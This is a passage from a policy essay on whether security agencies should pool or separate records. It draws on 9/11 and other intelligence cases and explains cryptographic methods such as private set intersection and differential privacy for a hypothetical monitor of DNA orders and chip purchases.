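This is good evidence that separation can lead to deaths, but the rules allowed more sharing than the officials following them thought. The NSA had approved passing its information to the criminal investigator, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case. The commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. Officials who expect punishment for sharing too much, and none for sharing too little, will probably hold back more than any rule requires, and anyone who designs compartments for chip and DNA records should expect this.

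Some of the other failures happened inside a single agency. In spring 2001, the CIA was trying to identify "Mukhtar", who seemed to be involved in planning attacks. In June it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28, a cable told its bin Laden unit that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. The CIA had all of this information, but no one connected the cable to the spring reports. At the FBI, an agent in Phoenix warned in a July memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to flight schools, but the managers he addressed it to didn't see it until after the September 11 attacks.

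### Following suspects and searching for patterns

In the Hazmi and Mihdhar case, which is often used to argue for pooling, the FBI needed information about two people whose names the government already had. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) distinguishes "subject-based" analysis, in which investigators start from a suspect and trace his connections, from "pattern-based" analysis, in which software searches everyone's records for signs of an attack. Jonas, who was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper, who worked at the libertarian Cato Institute, favor subject-based analysis and oppose the pattern-based kind.

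Subject-based analysis could have led investigators from Hazmi to other hijackers in August 2001. Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book, and a private investigator with a subscription to a public-records service might have located him. He and another hijacker booked tickets with the same address and Visa card, and a third booked his with the frequent-flyer number of Mohamed Atta, one of the pilots. The FBI could have used subpoenas to follow these links.

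Jonas and Harper give two reasons why searching for patterns would do worse. The first is that terrorist attacks are rare and differ from each other, so there are few examples for training software, whereas a bank can train software to spot card fraud on many thousands of cases a year. Looking for unusual behavior instead would mostly flag innocent people, and a terrorist could avoid detection by acting normally. The second reason is that searches would produce too many false alarms. Retailers who know their customers' incomes, magazines and children still get well over 90% of their guesses wrong when choosing whom to send advertising to. Those mistakes waste only postage, but a wrong guess about terrorism wastes an investigator's time and may put an innocent person under surveillance.

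Jonas and Harper's most concrete evidence is an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Just after September 11, he searched his files for people with traits that he thought suggested terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. The search produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper put the false positive rate above 99%, even with the benefit of hindsight.

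That seems to undervalue the method slightly. A random pick from 300 million Americans would be one of the 19 hijackers about once in 16 million tries, whereas one in every 240 names on Asher's list was a hijacker's. The list had 1,200 names, which investigators could check. Hindsight is the more serious objection, because Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. Nobody would have known to choose those traits in August, before the attacks.

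The argument applies less clearly to pattern searches by a catastrophe monitor. Jonas and Harper allow an exception for data already known to contain a high proportion of real terrorist information. DNA orders that match a dangerous virus come closer to this than phone bills do, because an attacker may have to place such an order even if he otherwise behaves normally. But there are even fewer engineered pandemics than terrorist attacks to learn from. Chatham House (2019), a British research institute, is more hopeful about prediction in general. It argues that most states already try to prevent attacks, which requires predicting them, and that well-regulated AI could improve both public safety and the protection of rights. Regulation can limit what happens to the people on a list, but it doesn't change how rare real attackers are. AI agents could also do much of the checking, which would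 make each false alarm cheaper to investigate but wouldn't reduce the number of innocent people examined.

### What the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know

Separation can also cause accidents. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where very few people knew what it was for. In a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. They told Segrè they would handle the purified uranium the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb needed and thought that any smaller amount was safe. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of enriched uranium in solution to start a chain reaction.

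Los Alamos sent Feynman to sort this out. The Army at first didn't want the plant's staff to learn how the material worked. Feynman, instructed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the laboratory couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Once the engineers understood the danger, they redesigned the plant. Feynman told the story to entertain an audience 30 years later, so the details deserve some caution.

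The officers never asked about water because they didn't know there was anything to ask. Need-to-know rules assume that somebody can tell who needs a fact, but it is hard for people to tell that they need a fact they have never heard of. The three-monitor design has the same weakness, because the DNA analyst must think of a question before the judge can approve it. If a chip analyst knew that a certain processor model was useless for biology, the DNA analyst might never find out. Oak Ridge also shows that a little sharing can be enough. The engineers needed to know some physics and why it mattered, but not how the bomb was designed.

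### A plot that analysts could have seen

The attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit in 2009 is the main counterexample to the idea that sharing information prevents attacks. The father of the bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that November that his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The NSA had picked up signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center could see both pieces of information, and Abdulmutallab's name was in the center's main database, but nobody moved him to the no-fly list. State Department staff who checked for a visa misspelled his name and missed his valid one.

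President Obama said that the agencies had shared the information. A commentary from AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, accepted this and concluded that "it is not the act of sharing that is important but the effect". In the terms used for the three monitors, the government had pooled the records but nobody had linked them.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from this within weeks. In the newspaper article *What Our Spies Can Learn From Toyota*, Garicano and Posner (2010) blamed a system of 16 agencies that couldn't combine the tips they received, and proposed merging most of them into four. In *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering*, Sims and Gallucci (2010) thought more sharing could make matters worse, because passing information around takes time and can garble it, and analysts who receive everything have more trouble finding the important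 item. They would let an embassy official who trusts a source flag a name to the airlines immediately, without first circulating it among the intelligence agencies. An airline employee who already had the father's warning might then have acted when the son paid cash and checked no bags.

Sending a name straight to the people who act on it is close to what a tip does, and it would probably have helped in 2009. But it also removes the step where somebody might notice a mistake. If the DNA monitor could tell every supplier to refuse Weber's orders because her biosafety officer was on leave, she might lose months of work before anyone reached the deputy.

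The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a different view from Sims and Gallucci. In *Fixing Intelligence Failures*, he argues that secrecy made sense in the Cold War because the Soviet Union ran sophisticated spies, but that sharing matters more against loosely organized plotters, who can't exploit shared information in the same way. His argument may be right about terrorist groups, but it doesn't cover a catastrophe monitor, whose files on laboratories and computing clusters would interest foreign governments a great deal.

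### When analysts copy each other

Governments can also fail because their analysts agree too easily. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) uses the economics of organizations to examine two American failures, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. The usual diagnosis of the attacks is that agencies shared too little, while in the Iraq case analysts converged on the same wrong answer. Centralizing intelligence helps with sharing, but it also encourages herding, in which people follow others' judgment instead of using their own evidence.

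A simple example shows why herding is costly. If three analysts each judge a case correctly 80% of the time, and they work independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

If the second and third defer to the first, the probability falls back to 0.80, even though the three agree more often than before.

Pooling can therefore make the three monitors' errors overlap, which makes pooling less useful. A chip analyst who knows that the DNA monitor has flagged Weber may find her processors more suspicious than he otherwise would. If such influence raised the overlap between two monitors from 5% to 50%, the number of innocent people with three flags would rise from 2,600 to 26,000. The monitors could reduce this influence by recording their own judgments before seeing anyone else's. In the three-monitor design, the chip monitor only answers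 a factual question about the number of processors, which leaves little room for herding.

The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* complains that the same people often call for agencies to work more closely together and to avoid groupthink, without noticing that these aims conflict. It also criticizes the post of director of national intelligence, which Congress created after the 9/11 Commission's report. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, identify a related confusion between centralizing, which gives authority to fewer bodies, and coordinating, which gets separate bodies to work together. A legislature can do one without the other. According to the National Academies' *Collaboration*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, fragmentation lets agencies specialize and stay close to the officials they serve,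 though it can hinder attempts to combine their expertise.

### What bulk phone records added

The NSA's phone-records program is the best public test of whether a large metadata stream helps investigators find threats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which had access to classified material, could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

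The records gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of people they already suspected, and they helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. But the leads mostly duplicated what the FBI was collecting for itself, and the board doubted that showing the absence of a threat to the country was a good enough reason for the public to accept the collection of everybody's phone records.

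The board rejected defenders' argument that the program would have exposed the September 11 plot, as Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* noted. The CIA had known about Mihdhar's visa for a year and a half, so it seems unlikely that it needed everyone's phone records to start looking for him. However, ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reported that two of the board's five members disagreed with the conclusions.

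In 2020 the board reviewed the program that replaced bulk collection. The program had cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from it, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led the FBI to look into a person and drop the matter, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

These reviews are fairly damaging, but serious plots are rare, and a short run of failures can't prove that a tool is useless. Suppose there were 15 plots during the period and the program helped with none. A tool that helped in 18% of plots would still have a 5% chance of that result, since $0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$. If one of the plots might have killed millions, a tool with that success rate would be worth having. The reviews also measured only what phone records added to the FBI's ordinary work on terrorism. The records could add more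 or less to an investigation of a suspicious DNA order, which the reviews didn't measure.

### The argument over Section 702

Section 702 has a better record. The same board concluded in July 2014 that it had been valuable. In one well-known success, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, wrote to it for help with explosives. But this program collects the content of messages to and from chosen foreigners, so its successes are weak evidence for the value of collecting everyone's metadata, or of pooling it with anything else.

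In 2026 the government publicized new examples of Section 702's successes, including a claim that it had helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told the site that he understood the need for such examples but found them frustrating because they show adversaries what the agency can do. Outsiders therefore get a few successes the government has selected, and can't tell how many investigations would have succeeded without the program.

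The fiercest argument is over why the FBI's reported searches for Americans in the data have fallen so sharply since 2022. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, credits reforms. He said both the Justice Department's inspector general and the privacy board's staff had wondered whether the FBI had become too cautious. If agents are now so wary that they skip searches they should make, they are repeating the mistake of August 2001. Privacy advocates doubt the count itself, because agents could use a filtering tool to pick out people in contact with a target, and the FBI didn't record those uses as searches. Gerstell acknowledged there was no data on whether all of those uses followed the rules.

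EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) adds that the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on information from data brokers, potentially covering millions of Americans. EPIC campaigns for stricter limits, so it has an interest in describing such plans as broadly as possible. Even so, such a tool would undercut the argument, often made by defenders of Section 702, that the program concerns foreigners.

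### Leaks, theft and wasted time

After September 11, American agencies opened many of their files to each other, which also let more people copy them. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. She could reach the cables because the State Department had put them on a network it shared with the military, partly in response to the failures before the attacks. After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, the department cut off the network's access to them.

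According to the agencies, Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 did more damage because he revealed how they collected intelligence. But the public also learned from the disclosures about the phone-records program, which the privacy board later concluded had no adequate legal basis under Section 215. People who agree with the board may count that disclosure as a benefit of wide access, though a leak of Weber's joined record would have no such benefit for her.

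The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ people is

$$1 - 0.9999^{\,n}$$

which is about 0.5% for one monitor with 50 analysts and 39% for a pool open to 5,000. The leak from the single monitor would also contain only one stream.

Outsiders will also try harder to steal pooled data, as Jonas and Harper warn. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. American officials attributed the theft to China. The Washington Post then reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing. The stolen files covered State Department employees, but the CIA kept its officers' files separate. Because of that separation, a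 Chinese analyst could compare the stolen files with a list of embassy staff and suspect that anyone missing from the files worked for the CIA.

Pooling also takes up investigators' time. FBI officials told The New York Times in 2006 that the NSA had sent them large numbers of phone numbers and email addresses in the months after September 11, and that nearly all of them led to dead ends or innocent people. Jonas and Harper point out that chasing false leads from pooled data takes investigators away from suspects they have already identified. In the invented example, acting on any two flags with overlapping errors would produce 33,800 false alarms. At one week each, checking them would occupy 650 investigators for a year.

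### Overseers outside the compartment

Even when it causes no missed attacks, separation can hide an agency's work from the people who are supposed to check it. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. The White House let so few people know about the program that for its first two years a single lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote the opinions that justified it, and his own superior in the office didn't know about it. When new lawyers gained access, they found serious flaws in his reasoning.

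The FISA court took over supervision of the phone records in May 2006, but no judge published an explanation of why the collection was legal until August 2013, after Snowden's disclosure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that former judges of the court said they would have made better decisions about new programs if they had heard from someone opposing the government's position. Nobody had arranged for an opposing lawyer, who would have needed access to the compartment.

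The judge in the three-monitor design would see the log of every search and could ask to open individual records when a log looked wrong. This check works only if the logs are complete. In 2024, Congress ordered the Justice Department to audit the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Jake Laperruque, a critic of the program quoted by CyberScoop, points out that the auditors depend on the FBI to record its searches and hand them over. The department learned about the filtering tool only around August 2024. Until then, auditors who checked every search in the FBI's log would have missed all the searches agents ran through the filter.

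## Finding matches without pooling the records

Agencies can find out who is on two lists without anyone seeing both, although the argument for pooling assumes they can't. Cryptographers have studied ways to do this since the 1980s. One method, private set intersection, lets parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about the lists. In the earlier invented example with overlapping errors, the three monitors together flagged 744,000 innocent people, 33,800 of whom had two or more flags. With private set intersection, the agencies could find everybody with two or more flags, while the other 710,000 people would stay known only to the monitor that had flagged them.

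### Two lists of five customers

Suppose the DNA monitor and the chip monitor each have a list of five customers, identified by phone number. They first agree on a public formula that turns any phone number into a number from 1 to 22. Each monitor then picks a secret key, 3 for the DNA monitor and 7 for the chip monitor. To encrypt a number, a monitor raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The order in which the monitors do this makes no difference, because

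$$(x^3)^7 = (x^7)^3 = x^{21}$$

Encryption with this property is called commutative. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes it as a building block for private set intersection, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses it to join two organizations' data on the same people.

The exchange has four steps:

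1. The DNA monitor encrypts its five numbers and sends them to the chip monitor.
2. The chip monitor encrypts them again with its own key and returns them in the same order.
3. The chip monitor encrypts its own five numbers, shuffles them and sends them too.
4. The DNA monitor adds its key to those five and looks for values that appear in both lists.

| List | Customer | Starting number | After the first key | After both keys |
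|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Weber | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| DNA | Khan | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| DNA | Ito | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| DNA | Lopez | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| DNA | Novak | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Chips | Weber | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Chips | Khan | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Chips | Olsen | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Chips | Park | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Chips | Reyes | 18 | 6 | 9 |

The values 12 and 8 appear in both lists. The DNA monitor knows the order of its own list, so it learns that Weber and Khan also own processors. It can't turn the chip monitor's other three values back into phone numbers without the chip monitor's key. The chip monitor learns only that the DNA list had five entries.

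Anyone could guess keys this small. Real systems use keys too large for any ordinary computer to find. A large quantum computer could find them, so an agency that saved the exchange might be able to read it years later.

The chip monitor can hide the names by shuffling the DNA monitor's entries before returning them. The DNA monitor still finds two matches but can't tell whose they are. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a paper about measuring advertising, mentions another variant that adds up numbers attached to the matching entries. This would let the DNA monitor learn that its two matching customers own 300 processors between them, without learning who they are.

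All of this requires the two lists to identify a person in exactly the same way. In the earlier linkage example, Weber gave the DNA supplier one phone number and the chip registry another, so the encrypted values would have nothing in common and the search would miss her. Protocols for approximate matching exist, but Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* that these protocols need far more computation and communication because they compare many more entries. A clerk would also find it hard to review the doubtful pairs without being able to read them.

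### The High Country Bandits and intersection warrants

The FBI once solved a case by finding the overlap between large lists of phone numbers. The High Country Bandits, two men who robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado, were the suspects, and a witness had seen one of them using a phone near a robbery. The FBI obtained records of every phone that had connected to the masts near three of the banks around the times of the robberies. These "tower dumps" contained about 150,000 numbers, only one of which appeared in all three sets, according to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* One of the robbers had carried that phone. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) gives four dumps and two matching numbers, but describes the same method. The FBI also received the numbers of about 150,000 other people, and outsiders don't know whether it kept them.

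*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposed "intersection warrants", which would have given the FBI only the robber's number. The system requires several government agencies to cooperate, and the researchers tested it with three, to correspond to the three branches of government.

The tower records go into a repository, where each phone number is encrypted under the keys of all three agencies. This encryption is randomized, so the same phone number looks different each time, and a thief who copied the repository couldn't tell whether one phone had been near two banks. When the agencies agree to run a search, each in turn removes its own layer of encryption and replaces it with a temporary layer of commutative encryption. After the third agency has done this, identical phone numbers look identical again, but nobody can read them. The agencies can then see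 how many numbers appear in all three sets.

If there are too many matches, any one agency can delete its temporary key so that nobody can read the results. Otherwise, the agencies remove the temporary layers from only the matching numbers. HuffPost suggests that the judge who issues the warrant should decide in advance how many of the sets a phone must appear in and how many phones the search may reveal. If the three tower dumps coincided with three concerts by the same singer, thousands of fans might match, and the search would stop without revealing any of them.

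The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 numbers. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford reduced this to 10.5 minutes in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) by using better computers and encrypting many numbers at once. At that rate, comparing the 780,000 flags in the invented monitoring example would take just under an hour, so speed is not a good reason for investigators to insist on readable lists.

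Police still compare such lists unencrypted. FindLaw describes a sheriff's office that, while investigating a series of burglaries, got warrants for cell tower data and found four phones that had been near every break-in. Some judges have held that these tower dumps are unconstitutional, according to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional*. An intersection warrant might partly answer their objection, since officers would see only the matching numbers. But phone companies would still have to hand over everyone's records in encrypted form, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds.

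### Private contact chaining

The 2016 work also covers contact chaining, the hop-by-hop search that the NSA ran on phone records. This search is difficult because each phone company has records of only its own customers' calls, and the agencies aren't supposed to see any of those records.

A warrant names a target's phone number, a maximum number of hops and a maximum number of contacts. The agencies send the target's number to his phone company, encrypted so that only that company can read it. The company encrypts the number under all the agencies' keys and returns it for the agencies' list. It also returns the number of each of his contacts, encrypted for the contact's own phone company. The agencies can't read these numbers, but they can forward them to the right companies, which do the same for the next hop. If a number other than the target's has more contacts than the warrant allows,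 as a busy shop's would, the agencies don't follow its calls.

Segal and colleagues tested this on a Slovakian social network with 1.6 million users, divided among four servers that stood in for phone companies. One search returned 27,338 encrypted numbers in 110 seconds. Search time grew in proportion to the number of results, and searches returned about 197 numbers a second on average. At that average rate, it would take about 36 minutes to return the 427,575 numbers that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated for three hops from one seed.

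The agencies end up with a long list that no single agency can read. To get any names, they have to compare it with another list, such as customers whose DNA orders had raised an alarm. Weber's number would become readable only if she were on both lists. The NSA's analysts, by contrast, could read every number a search returned.

Each phone company still learns which of its customers the search reached and how many hops they were from the target. This lets the company check on the agencies to some extent, but an employee could also use it to warn the target. The privacy guarantee assumes that every participant follows the protocol and that no phone company secretly works with an agency.

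### Screening DNA orders without reading them

SecureDNA, which launched in late 2022, uses similar mathematics to compare DNA orders with a secret list of hazards. It aims to keep the screener from learning a laboratory's sequences and to keep customers from learning exactly what is on the list, because that knowledge could help someone evade the screening.

The DNA company's software turns a sequence $s$ into a number $M(s)$ and disguises it by raising it to a random power $r$. It sends the result to several key servers, each of which holds only a share of the secret key $k$. They apply their shares, and the software combines the replies and removes the disguise:

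$$\left(\left(M(s)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = M(s)^{k}$$

The hazard database stores its dangerous sequences in the same encrypted form, so it can check for a match without reading the order. SecureDNA therefore prevents a second organization from collecting everyone's orders, but the DNA company still has files on the customer and the sequence, because it has to make the DNA.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw found without breaking the cryptography. The servers couldn't verify which DNA company they were communicating with, and an attacker who had already compromised part of the system could use this to get around query limits. With unlimited queries, an attacker could learn parts of the hazard list. The auditors considered the risk low, and SecureDNA fixed the flaw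 in its next version.

To enforce the limits, the servers record when each DNA company asks for screening and how many sequences it submits, but they can't read the sequences. A rival might learn something from a company's order volume, although it reveals much less than the sequences would.

A chip monitor could disclose less without advanced cryptography. If the rule only requires a chip to be in a permitted country, the server that times the chip's reply could pass on just a "yes" or "not confirmed" and delete the delay and the network address. But both the agency and the chip's owner would have to trust whoever ran the server.

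### Linking records for statistics

Governments also join records for research, where nobody needs to know who the people are. Verslype and colleagues designed a system called LetheLink with a government body that links citizens' social, tax and health data. At present, a board of scientists, lawyers and privacy specialists must first approve a researcher's query. The government body then receives identifiable records from each data provider, joins them and removes the identities.

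Under the new protocol, the linking body has no data of its own. It receives only the records of people who appear in every provider's dataset, with pseudonyms in place of identifiers. The providers learn nothing about each other's data, not even how many people matched. In the three-monitor design, a registrar knew every customer's name and codes. A protocol like this could do some of the registrar's work without such a list. But the linking body would still receive a joined record for each person who matched, and the details in that record could identify the person.

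The linking body also wanted to set a minimum number of matches, below which it would receive no records. An intersection warrant has the opposite safeguard, a maximum. The limits differ because a single match probably exposes somebody in statistical work but is the best possible result for a detective. An agency using one system for both purposes would have to decide which limit applied to each query.

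A test by Boyd and colleagues could help auditors measure the mosaic effect before anyone pools the data. They designed it for people who want to know whether the facts they have posted online single them out. It splits each record between two servers, so that either half looks random alone. Together, the servers check whether the number of people who fit a chosen combination of facts is below a fixed threshold, without learning the number or the facts. On a million records, this takes less than a second after some preparatory computation. An auditor could use a similar test to check whether fewer than 10 people at an institute share a certain combination of chip and DNA purchases. The user can't choose the threshold, because someone who could try 10, then 9, then 8 would find the exact count.

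### Noise and a joint privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. A method $M$ for producing statistics is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

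The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss. If $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, any result is at most twice as likely with Weber's real record as with a different one in its place, so the published figure can at most double the odds an observer gives to a guess about her. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the standard method for counts adds noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 2 people.

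*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) sets out the basic composition rule, under which $k$ releases with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each can have a total loss of up to $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, the odds could double with every release, so three releases could multiply them by 8 and ten by 1,024. These are worst cases, but they explain why the three monitors would need a joint budget. A monitor that kept its own loss to $\ln 2$ might seem to be protecting Weber, but her total loss could be three times as high because she is in all three datasets. To keep the total at $\ln 2$, each monitor would have to limit its loss to a third of that, which would raise the typical error in a count from 2 people to 6.

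Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, connects this rule to the mosaic effect. Older methods check one table or cell at a time, while differential privacy measures the combined privacy loss from everything published from a dataset. He calls this both its main advantage and its main difficulty. Statisticians would ideally know every table they will ever publish before releasing the first, because each later release adds to the total loss. Three agencies would also have to agree on who controls the privacy budget and who stops publishing when it runs out.

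An error of 6 hardly matters to a legislator who wants to know whether about 1,000 people are in both the chip and DNA lists. But noise ruins a search for one person, because the definition requires the answer to be almost as likely whichever way her record reads. In the earlier example, a judge allowed the DNA monitor to ask whether a customer controlled more than 50 processors, and a "yes" multiplied the odds that she was planning an attack by 10. With $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, the chip monitor could give the true answer only two times in three. If half of planners and 5% of ordinary customers have the processors, a "yes" would then multiply the odds by only

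$$\frac{0.50 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.50 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.05 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{0.50}{0.35} \approx 1.4$$

The noise would protect a real attacker as well as it protected Weber. Investigators need exact answers about particular people, so the monitors could use differential privacy in their public reports but not in their investigations.

### What the cryptography can't prevent

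A match discloses that a person is in both sets of records. In the invented example, 20,000 people were in the DNA orders, 40,000 were in the chip register and 1,000 were in both. Private set intersection would hide the other 19,000 DNA customers from the chip monitor and the other 39,000 chip owners from the DNA monitor. But the DNA monitor would learn which 1,000 of its customers also had chips, and joined records reveal the most about these people.

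A monitor can rebuild the pooled records by running repeated queries. The DNA monitor could run one search against everyone with more than 50 processors, another against everyone with more than 500, and a third against everyone who had called a certain phone number. Each result would add another detail to its file on Weber.

Revealing only the number of matches can still expose who is on a list. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, study attackers who submit one group of people after another and compare the counts. If the count is zero or equals the size of the group, the attacker learns whether each person in it is on the other party's list. In their example, three of eight people are on the list, and the attacker has two queries, the first of which covers all eight. If the second covers a random four, the attacker learns the status of 0.57 people on average. If it covers a random two,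 the average is 0.93. A quota on queries slows the attack, but an attacker who knows the quota can choose the groups that reveal the most within it. Adding fake matches, as *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes, makes the count uncertain but also less accurate.

An analyst could look for one person even more easily by using false entries. If they submitted Weber's phone number along with four invented ones, a count of one would show that she was on the other list. The encryption hides the entries, so the other monitor can't tell that four of them are fake. To limit this, suppliers could sign each real customer's entry, and the protocol could reject unsigned ones. An analyst could then no longer check on a journalist who had never bought DNA, but could still check on a real customer.

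Keyholders also have to remain independent. If all three agencies in an intersection warrant colluded, they could decrypt the whole repository, which Segal and colleagues say would be equivalent to having no meaningful accountability. A president can press agencies to share, as the order on information silos shows, so at least one keyholder would have to be outside the president's control. Boyd and colleagues suggest that two competing social media companies or two civil liberties groups could run the servers in their system. Security agencies would probably resist giving such a group a veto over an investigation.

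The protocol that finds a phone near three robbed banks can also find everyone who attended three protests, so someone still has to decide which queries are legitimate. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford respond to critics who told them that a compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that it allowed everything. They accept that surveillance works this way now but argue that voters and courts could demand better.

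Warrants, query quotas and public logs would help with different problems:

| Problem | Warrant | Query quota | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match discloses something | Requires a reason first and can cap the number of people revealed | Limits the number of searches, but one search can reveal many people | Shows how many people the searches identified |
| Repeated queries rebuild the pool | Helps if the judge sees the earlier queries | Slows it down | Can expose an unusual number of queries |
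| False entries probe for one person | Makes the probe unlawful but doesn't detect it | Limits the number of attempts | Helps only if auditors can check the entries |
| Keyholders collude | Makes it unlawful but doesn't prevent it | No help, because they can avoid the protocol | No help, for the same reason |
| The query has an improper purpose | The main safeguard, if the judge is willing to refuse | Little help | Lets the public object to the kinds of search that agencies run |

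A public log could list the date, the kind of records, the legal basis and the number of people revealed without naming anyone, with a delay for active investigations. HuffPost suggests requiring an oversight agency in the legislative branch to confirm that it has counted a warrant before anyone can unlock the records. This would make it harder for officials to leave a search out of the statistics.

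The protocols also handle only queries designed in advance. Analysts can't browse encrypted records and notice something unexpected, so these methods wouldn't prevent a failure like the one at Oak Ridge. Feigenbaum and Ford report that some critics saw no point in building a whole data system for one or two operations. They recommend starting with set intersection, because agencies already use it routinely.

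Other critics worried about what would happen if the protocols worked well. Officials might cite the research, which covers only a few specific operations, as proof that mass surveillance is harmless. Engineers may also eventually be able to route calls while creating less metadata, and agencies that could search metadata privately would have a stronger case for blocking that change. Feigenbaum and Ford consider both concerns reasonable. They still favor the work because they expect democratic governments to keep seeking private information that might help catch criminals and terrorists, and they see no better alternative.
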